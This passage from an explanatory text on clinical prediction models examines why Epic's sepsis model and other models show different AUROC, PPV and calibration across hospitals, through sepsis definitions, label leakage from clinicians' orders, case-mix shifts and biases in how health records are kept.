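| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. Of the patients who triggered no alert, 95% did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% among all patients.

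The researchers used only the scores from before sepsis began. A later score is useless as a warning, and it can be high simply because treatment has started. Suppose a patient's score is 3 until sepsis begins at hour 20, then rises to 40 at hour 22, after the doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If testers use the highest score from the whole stay, the model appears to have predicted this case, even though the score stayed low until after sepsis began.

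The model raised alerts in 18% of stays. If staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for the same policy, but eight fits the counts above. If staff re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

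The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed, meaning that they did not receive antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but it is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag, 60% received antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 gives about 870 patients whom clinicians missed. The model flagged 21% of these patients, whose doctors most needed a warning, compared with 39% of those who received antibiotics in time.

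### The dispute over the definition

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses better because it produces fewer false alerts, but it would also miss more cases than the 67% that the model missed at the low threshold. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

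Epic also objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals do before they turn the model on. Two Epic clinicians write in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that predictive models need analysis and tuning in each clinical setting, and that Epic supplies a tool hospitals can use to check the sepsis model on their own patients. The objection only partly applies to version 1, because its coefficients are fixed. A hospital can change the threshold and how staff respond to alerts, but not how the model ranks patients. Anyone who uses the tool must also decide which patients count as having sepsis.

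The company's third point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is a benefit if staff act on the alerts, but the model raised alerts in 38 stays for every such patient. Epic also said, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the model can identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians do, a figure that describes the best cases. At five hospitals in another US health system, clinicians typically acted first, a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds, according to EHRIntelligence.

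"We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Singh told the university, without accusing Epic of a miscalculation. He considers a definition based only on billing codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning to hospitals or patients.

Other results for version 1 also suggest that the label matters a great deal. The AUROCs that Dutta and colleagues cite for it range from 0.47 to 0.83. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, and got 0.83. Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before treatment and got 0.47. The label cannot explain the whole range, because the patients differed too. In one emergency department, version 1 reached 0.77 under Sepsis-3, a definition Epic had not used to train it.

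Epic has also pointed to lower sepsis mortality at hospitals that use the model, including those of Prisma Health in South Carolina. Fewer deaths would matter more than any AUROC, but measured mortality also depends on which patients are labeled as having sepsis. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study relied on billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to detect milder cases. If a hospital codes 100 patients a year as having sepsis and 20 of them die, coding another 50 with milder cases, of whom two die, would lower mortality from 20% to about 15% without any change in care.

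Epic changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3 in version 2 of the model. It began work on that version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed its first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that Epic was also reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

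### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

A model can achieve a high AUROC by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of those 50 and in 60 of the other 950, and they order antibiotics for all 100. A program that raises an alert whenever someone orders antibiotics has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no alert is the average of the two, here 0.87. The program uses no measurement of the patient's condition, and every alert comes after the doctor has acted.

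The accuracy of such a program also depends on local prescribing habits. If doctors at another hospital order antibiotics for 300 of the 950 patients without sepsis, perhaps because more of these patients are having surgery, specificity drops to 68% and the AUROC to 0.74.

Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, and measured how much it might affect version 1. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%), under a definition combining the CDC and SEP-1 rules. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

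| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Excluding only the scores from after the official start of sepsis, as the 2021 study had done, therefore leaves in many scores from after doctors had begun to act. When only scores from before any such order are counted, a PPV of 5% is about what staff would achieve by picking patients at random.

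The AUROC was 0.61 when the cut-off was the order for fluids and 0.53 when it was the order for blood cultures. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make that order a particularly good clue to their thinking.

But an earlier cut-off also gives a model less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. They left out orders, which can reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The comparison model's AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09,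 which suggests that more than half of Epic's loss came from the earlier cut-off itself and the rest from the doctors' orders. This is a rough estimate, since the two models also differ in other ways.

Version 1 is probably slightly more accurate than 0.47 suggests. The confidence interval (0.46 to 0.48) lies below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. One likely reason is that long stays give patients without sepsis more chances to get a high score, as in the test by Tuttle and colleagues. At Michigan those patients stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours and usually had an order before then. This imbalance would also lower the 0.62. It does not justify the 0.87, which includes scores from after the sepsis had begun.

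### One model under three definitions

Comparisons between hospitals mix the effect of the label with the effects of every other difference between them. Dutta and colleagues isolated the label's effect by testing one set of scores against three definitions of sepsis. They ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, from March to August 2024, without showing staff the scores. The health system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters, with Sepsis-3 as the label. The test covered 198,494 encounters, including emergency visits that ended without admission.

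| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to start | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 although the model, the hospitals and the patients were the same. For comparison, the median AUROC of the cardiovascular models reviewed by Wessler and colleagues was 0.04 lower in external validation than in development. If a hospital measures an AUROC of 0.85 for a model reported at 0.94, the entire difference may therefore be due to a different definition of sepsis.

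The AUROC varied more among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart. It was 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under ASE.

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but did better on SEP-1, possibly because SEP-1 relies on vital signs and laboratory results, which the model receives as inputs, and dates sepsis later, when patients are more obviously ill. Under ASE, half of the cases began within 1.7 hours of arrival, so the model had little time to collect data. Dutta and colleagues did not test these explanations.

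The model's area under the precision-recall curve is highest for Sepsis-3 because that definition labels more patients as septic. Guessing would give areas of 0.012 for SEP-1, 0.029 for Sepsis-3 and 0.020 for ASE. The model's areas are about 13, 8 and 6 times as large, which ranks the definitions in the same order as their AUROCs.

The model produced many false alerts even under the definition it was trained on. Dutta and colleagues report results for Sepsis-3 at a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The model flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. Its positive predictive value was 11%, so staff would have to check about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

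Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test with only the scores from before treatment. When the cut-off was the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1 but not under Sepsis-3 or ASE. They contrast this with the steep fall that Kamran and colleagues found for version 1. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Dutta and colleagues set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic under Sepsis-3, and no later than that under ASE. Their main analysis had therefore already left out nearly all the scores that the new cut-off would remove. Only SEP-1, the definition under which the AUROC fell, allows sepsis to begin well after treatment.

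The result was different for lactate tests. With only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both figures should have fallen if the model had only lost a clue. A more likely explanation is that this cut-off also changed which patients were in the analysis, leaving a sicker and more uniform group in which sepsis was more common. The 0.75 therefore does not measure how much version 2 depends on doctors' suspicions. That dependence is still worth measuring because the model's inputs still include medicines and procedures.

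### A vendor's model for children

Sepsis in children has its own definitions, and the current one, the Phoenix criteria, dates from 2024. Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025) describes a multicentre study as the first to use AI models to predict sepsis in children under these criteria. Models in use before 2024 must have been trained on a different label.

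*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested one such model at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted the team to meet about the child. The evaluation covered 268,102 visits before the hospitals introduced the alert and 331,061 afterwards. Its method of counting predictions accounted for the threshold and for when alerts appeared in practice. The model performed worse than the vendor had reported, and the researchers say local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations make published figures hard to reproduce.

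Sepsis was very rare in these children, at about 3 in every 1,000 visits, so even an accurate model would raise mostly false alerts.

Treatment nevertheless became somewhat faster. The average time to the first dose of fluids fell by 16.7 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though the confidence interval just includes no change. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), though this could be due to chance. Over the same period, the share of visits labelled as sepsis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the extra cases were milder ones that staff would previously have missed, the death rate would have fallen even if the alert had prevented no deaths.

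## Different patients and different rates of disease

Two hospitals can define and record sepsis in the same way, run the same model, and still get different results because they treat different patients. A sound model can therefore look worse at a new hospital without making any new kind of error.

### Fewer cases, as many false alerts

Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals. Sepsis occurs in 7% of patients at one and 2% at the other. The counts per 1,000 patients are as follows.

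| | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (60%) | 42 | 12 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (10%) | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 42 / 135 = 31% | 12 / 110 = 11% |

The two hospitals get about the same number of false alerts, because most patients at both do not have sepsis, but the second gets far fewer correct ones. Staff have to check about three flagged patients to find one case of sepsis at the first hospital and about nine at the second.

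Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's version 2 at four health systems is an example of this. They set the threshold separately at each system so that sensitivity was always 60%.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
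| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given MetroHealth a PPV of about 50%.

### How far the predicted risks shift

A change in the rate of disease also makes the predicted risks wrong, and the size of the error is easy to derive. As Bayes' theorem showed for label shift, every patient's odds change by the same factor as the hospital's overall odds. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a shift. If π₁ is the rate of disease at the old hospital and π₂ the rate at the new one, then

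new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π₂ / (1 − π₂)] − log[π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

When the rate of disease falls from 7% to 2%, the log-odds shift by about −1.3. A predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Adding −1.3 gives −2.15, a risk of about 10%. The same shift turns a predicted 5% into 1.4% and a predicted 80% into 52%.

Every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount, so their ranking by risk stays the same. In a logistic regression, the constant α is wrong but the β coefficients are still right. The calibration slope stays at 1, while calibration-in-the-large falls from 0 to −1.3.

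A model for radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung after radiotherapy, overestimated risk in an outside group of 100 patients, where the condition was less common than in the development group. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports similar AUROCs of 0.71 in development and 0.72 in the outside group. The calibration slope was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1, but calibration-in-the-large was −1.04, so the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. The outside group had only 25 cases, so its AUROC is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.83).

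### Whether the disease looks the same everywhere

The derivation assumes that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) links this assumption to the direction of cause and effect.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the inputs. For example, a heart attack causes chest pain and changes in the heart's electrical trace. Van Amsterdam treats a change of patients in diagnosis as label shift, which affects calibration but not the AUROC. In prognosis, the inputs often help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol do for a future heart attack. A change of patients is then covariate shift, which affects the AUROC but leaves a correct model calibrated.

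In one simulation, van Amsterdam builds a diagnostic model in a setting where 20% of patients have the disease and tests it in one where 50% do. The overall odds of disease are four times as high in the second setting, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 50%. The model's AUROC is 0.76 in both settings.

Van Amsterdam then tested the idea on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models, from the data used in the review by Wessler and colleagues. The theory implies that AUROCs should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and the variance of the relative change in AUROC was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, concerned diagnosis. The data also had no numerical measures of calibration, so van Amsterdam could not check whether prognostic models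 stay better calibrated.

The pneumonitis model does not fit the theory well. It predicts a later complication, so its calibration should have been the more stable measure, but it was the less stable one. One explanation van Amsterdam allows for is that the hospitals differ in some cause of the outcome that the model does not include.

Sepsis models use both effects of sepsis, such as raised lactate, and risk factors for it, such as old age, so both the AUROC and calibration may change when the patients do. Systematic reviews have found that even for purely diagnostic tests, sensitivity and specificity vary with the rate of disease, which researchers call the spectrum effect. A specialist hospital may see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect, but its patients without the disease may also be sicker and harder to tell apart from those with it.

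Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same across several hospitals, the most likely reason is that the hospitals had similar patients, so they were an easy test of the model. For a diagnostic model, a steady AUROC with shifting calibration is better evidence that the model can handle a change of patients.

### Why similar patients are harder to rank

AUROC depends on how much patients differ in risk. To see how strongly, suppose a model predicts each patient's true risk, the outcome is rare, and the predicted log-odds, L, follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

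Because the outcome is rare, patients without it are nearly the whole group, and their log-odds have almost the same distribution as everyone's. A patient's risk is also nearly equal to the odds, e^L. Among patients who have the outcome, each value of L therefore appears in proportion to e^L times its frequency in the whole group:

e^L × exp[−(L − m)² / 2s²] is proportional to exp[−(L − m − s²)² / 2s²]

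The right-hand side is another normal curve of the same width, centred s² higher. The AUROC is the chance that a random patient from this curve scores higher than a random patient from the original one. The difference between two such patients has an average of s² and a standard deviation of s√2, so

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / s√2) = Φ(s / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

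When s is 1.2, about two thirds of patients have odds within a factor of 3.3 of the typical patient's, and the AUROC is Φ(0.85), or 0.80. When s is 0.6, the factor is 1.8 and the AUROC is Φ(0.42), or 0.66. Every predicted risk is correct in both groups, so the lower AUROC could be raised only by adding inputs that reveal further differences between the patients, not by adjusting the coefficients.

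Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula from different assumptions. They do not need the outcome to be rare, but they assume that the log-odds are normally distributed, with equal spread, in patients with the outcome and in those without it. In 1,600 simulated scenarios, the formula was very accurate for AUROCs up to somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9. They also tested it on 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks. For a model that used more than 30 inputs to predict death within 30 days, the formula gave 0.855 and the actual AUROC was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.79 instead of 0.76, probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

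The average log-odds, m, no longer appears in the formula, so a higher rate of disease does not in itself lower the AUROC. The two often occur together because hospitals with a lot of sepsis tend to have few patients who are obviously well.

### Version 2 at Mass General Brigham

The test of Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham shows how much the choice of patients matters within one health system. Dutta and colleagues report results separately by how patients arrived. The figures below use the Sepsis-3 definition.

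| Patients | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

The overall AUROC is 0.89, but it is only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who account for 74% of all sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 70% of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department. AUROC is calculated over pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and in only 15% of these pairs were both patients admitted from the emergency department. The other pairs must average about 0.91 to produce the overall figure.

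In about half of all pairs, doctors admitted the patient with sepsis from the emergency department and sent the patient without sepsis home. Ranking these pairs correctly raises the model's AUC, but doctors have already told many of these patients apart by deciding whom to admit. A hospital that ran the same model only on patients admitted from its emergency department could measure an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.89, even if nothing else differed.

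The AUROC also fell as patients became more urgent, as graded by nurses in US emergency departments, who assess on arrival how quickly each patient needs care. It was 0.95 for "less urgent" patients, 0.88 for "urgent", 0.86 for "emergent" and 0.74 for "immediate", while the sepsis rate rose from 0.1% to 18.2%. The AUROC for less urgent patients is based on only 30 sepsis cases. The assumption behind the log-odds shift does not hold across these groups, because if they had differed only in how common sepsis was, their AUROCs would have been about the same.

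Dutta and colleagues scored individual predictions over the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to "risk compression", meaning that patients in intensive care all have a raised risk, and many have abnormal results whether or not they have sepsis.

The model's inputs may also mean something different in intensive care, which would make its predictions wrong as well as bunched together. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined one hospital where a team of experts had confirmed every sepsis case. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate had a consistent association in all nine hospital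 services. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so a smaller intensive care group could explain some of the gap.

PPV can be higher in one group of patients than in another even when AUROC is lower. For patients admitted from the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 18, and PPV at that threshold was 19.5%. For all encounters, PPV was 11% at a threshold of 9. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the admitted patients, which helped to raise PPV even though the model ranked their risk less accurately. Sensitivity was lower for the admitted patients, at 69% compared with 82%, and the system would still have flagged 36% of them.

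### Version 1 at nine hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, asked whether differences between patients could explain the uneven results of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. They tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. These nine results dominate the pooled sepsis figure in the review by Patel and colleagues, who obtained the separate AUROCs by writing to the researchers. The table lists the hospitals by sepsis rate.

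| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). This fits the decline in accuracy from the emergency department to intensive care at Mass General Brigham.

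Sepsis rate and AUROC have a strong correlation of −0.80, but it depends heavily on the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%. Without them, the correlation is −0.21. Among the other seven hospitals, the one with the lowest AUROC has a middling sepsis rate, and the one with the highest sepsis rate has one of the higher AUROCs.

Even a strong correlation across nine hospitals could not show which factor matters. Hospitals that treat a lot of cancer also tend to have more patients with several illnesses and more sepsis. They may differ in other ways, such as how often staff take blood cultures, which affects both the model's inputs and the number of patients who meet a definition of sepsis. A correlation between hospitals also does not show that the model ranks cancer patients badly. It might rank them as well as it ranks other patients and fail at those hospitals for another reason.

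The formula for AUROC gives a rough idea of whether more uniform patients could fully explain the low AUROC. For a correct model, an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a spread in log-odds of about 0.82, and 0.54 to a spread of 0.14. At the hospital with the lowest AUROC, two thirds of patients would then have odds of sepsis within about 15% of the typical patient's. Such uniformity is hard to believe across 233,875 hospital stays. More uniform patients may have lowered the AUROC there, but probably either the model's predictions were also wrong or the label was poor.

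Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern with version 2. The AUROC was lower at Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients came from specialist referral centres, than at Emory and MetroHealth. They suggest that the timing of sepsis may also explain the gap, because sepsis that begins later in a stay is harder to predict. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 60% to 72% of cases at Emory and MetroHealth, but in only 39% to 44% at Michigan and Oregon. Another possible explanation is that the researchers excluded patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using such early scores. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

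Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. AUROC is higher there, but sepsis is less common, which tends to lower the positive predictive value (PPV). In the four-system test, PPV was 20% at MetroHealth, compared with 13% at Michigan and 26% at Oregon.

### Telling a change of patients from a wrong model

A hospital that measures a low AUROC needs to know whether its patients are hard to rank by risk or the model is wrong for them. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) propose comparing the hospital's patients with those used to develop the model before judging the model.

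There are two ways to compare the development patients with the new ones. One is to pool them and fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts which group a patient comes from. Its inputs include the outcome and everything the clinical model uses. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable. The other is to compare the average and the standard deviation of the clinical model's predicted log-odds in the two groups. A smaller standard deviation in the new group means its patients are more alike, so the clinical model's AUROC should fall even if the model is right. A different average means the model predicts a different rate of disease.

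Next, testers measure the model's AUROC, calibration slope and calibration-in-the-large in the new patients, then interpret the results according to how much these patients differ from the original ones. Good results show only that the model's performance is reproducible if the two groups are nearly identical, but they are evidence that the model works in other settings if the groups clearly differ. If AUROC falls by about as much as a narrower spread of predictions would explain, the difference in patients is the likely cause. A poor calibration slope suggests overfitting or inputs that have different effects in the new group.

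Debray and colleagues show this with a model for blood clots in the leg, built on data from 1,295 primary care patients. The model uses seven patient characteristics and a blood test called D-dimer. The researchers tested it on three other groups of patients.

| | Development | Primary care 1 | Primary care 2 | Secondary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Had a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
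| Abnormal D-dimer | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
| AUROC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The first primary care group looked almost the same as the development patients, with a nearly identical spread of predicted log-odds (1.45 and 1.47), so the AUROC of 0.76 is a test of reproducibility. But fewer of these patients had clots (16%, compared with 22% of the development patients), and the predicted risks were too high. The log-odds formula gives a shift of −0.39 for that fall in rate. The measured shift was −0.52, with a standard error of 0.11, so the change in rate could account for the whole error.

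Clots were even rarer in the second primary care group. The same formula predicts a shift of −0.64, but calibration-in-the-large was only −0.05. Far fewer of these patients had an abnormal D-dimer, so the model had already predicted lower risks for them. A fall in the rate of disease therefore harms calibration less when the model's inputs reflect the fall.

In secondary care, the actual odds of a clot were nearly twice the predicted odds. The patients looked less likely to have clots than the development patients did, but had them about as often, so a hospital that compared only the rates would have expected accurate predictions. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks an important predictor. For example, general practitioners may refer patients to hospital because of something the model does not record.

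The AUROC rose in the two groups that differed most from the development patients, because their predicted risks were more spread out. A difference in case mix can just as easily make a model look better as worse.

This method is hard to use mainly because it needs the development patients' data, which a hospital using a commercial model is unlikely to have. Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish at least the average and standard deviation of the predicted log-odds. They still want clinicians to help interpret the results, because a membership model misses differences in any factor it doesn't include.

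Later methods estimate how much of the change in AUROC comes from case mix. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes how to calculate, from the predicted risks at the new hospital alone, the AUROC to expect if those risks are all correct. Gulati and colleagues made a similar calculation for the cardiovascular models. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) applies the idea to the whole ROC curve.

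The invented sepsis score shows how such a measure works. Its AUROC was 0.81 at hospital A and 0.69 at both hospital B and hospital C. Hospital B had the same spread of predicted risks as A, so correct predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.81 there too. The whole fall at B therefore comes from wrong predictions. At hospital C, even correct predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.69, so the whole fall there comes from differences in the patients.

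This calculation works only if the scores are risks. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from Epic's version 2 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital would first have to convert the scores into risks using its own patients' outcomes.

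## Records that reflect how a hospital works

Two hospitals with identical patients would still have different records, because a record holds only what staff decided to measure, order and write down. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) points out that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. A high white blood cell count enters the record only if someone orders the test.

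Staff test sicker patients more often. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, *Hidden in plain sight*, 2014).

Hospital records contain signs of what staff were thinking, and a model can use these to predict more accurately. The gain lasts only where staff make the same decisions for the same reasons.

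### Lactate at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals D and E have identical groups of 1,000 patients each, and 50 patients in each group have sepsis. Doctors at D measure lactate only when they are worried about a patient, so they measure it in 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. Doctors at E measure it in every patient on admission.

At hospital D, whether lactate was measured is alone enough to predict the outcome with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, for an AUROC of 0.85. At hospital E, every patient has the test, so the same input can't distinguish between patients and its AUROC is 0.5.

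The result of the test also means something different at each hospital. The table gives the share of patients with sepsis in each group.

| | Hospital D (tests on suspicion) | Hospital E (tests everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 24 of 43 (56%) | 27 of 65 (42%) |
| Normal lactate | 16 of 92 (17%) | 23 of 935 (2.5%) |
| Not measured | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | none |

The two hospitals have the same kinds of patients, the same disease and the same blood test, but a patient with a normal result at D had worried a doctor, while one at E is usually fairly well. A model that learned the risks in the first column has an AUROC of 0.87 at D and 0.75 at E. At E it also predicts about 199 cases of sepsis instead of 50, mainly because it assigns a 17% risk to each of the 935 patients with normal lactate.

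A model moved from E to D would make the opposite mistake. It would assign a 2.5% risk of sepsis to D's 92 patients with normal results, although 17% of them have sepsis. It would also need a rule for the 865 patients with no result.

### What the time of a blood test predicts

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information the decision to order a laboratory test carries about a patient's survival. They took all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked whether each was recorded as alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 tests, they compared how well the result and the circumstances of the order predicted survival. The circumstances were the hour, the day of the week, whether the patient had had the test before and, if so, how long ago.

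For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and more likely to survive for the other 22. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The effect was strong for white cell counts. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal count survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also much more common in inpatients, but the clinical setting accounted for only part of the pattern.

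For 174 kinds of test, the result or the circumstances of the order improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. The circumstances were the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). But each model used only one kind of test, so the finding does not mean that order times would predict better than a full set of results. The models also predicted long-term survival, which is a less immediate concern for a doctor than sepsis.

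Both hospitals belonged to the same network, and the study did not test the models elsewhere. If another hospital drew routine blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour of a test would be a much weaker sign of who was in danger, and the models could fail there. Agniel and colleagues still object to treating such patterns as noise, because a model that handles them explicitly can use them to infer a patient's health.

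### Treatment hidden in the outcome

Doctors' decisions also affect the outcomes that a model learns to predict. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

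Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A doctor who sent such a patient home because a model predicted a low risk of death would be withholding the care that had kept the risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not see what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients to fit a model whose separate terms doctors can inspect as graphs. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier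 or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

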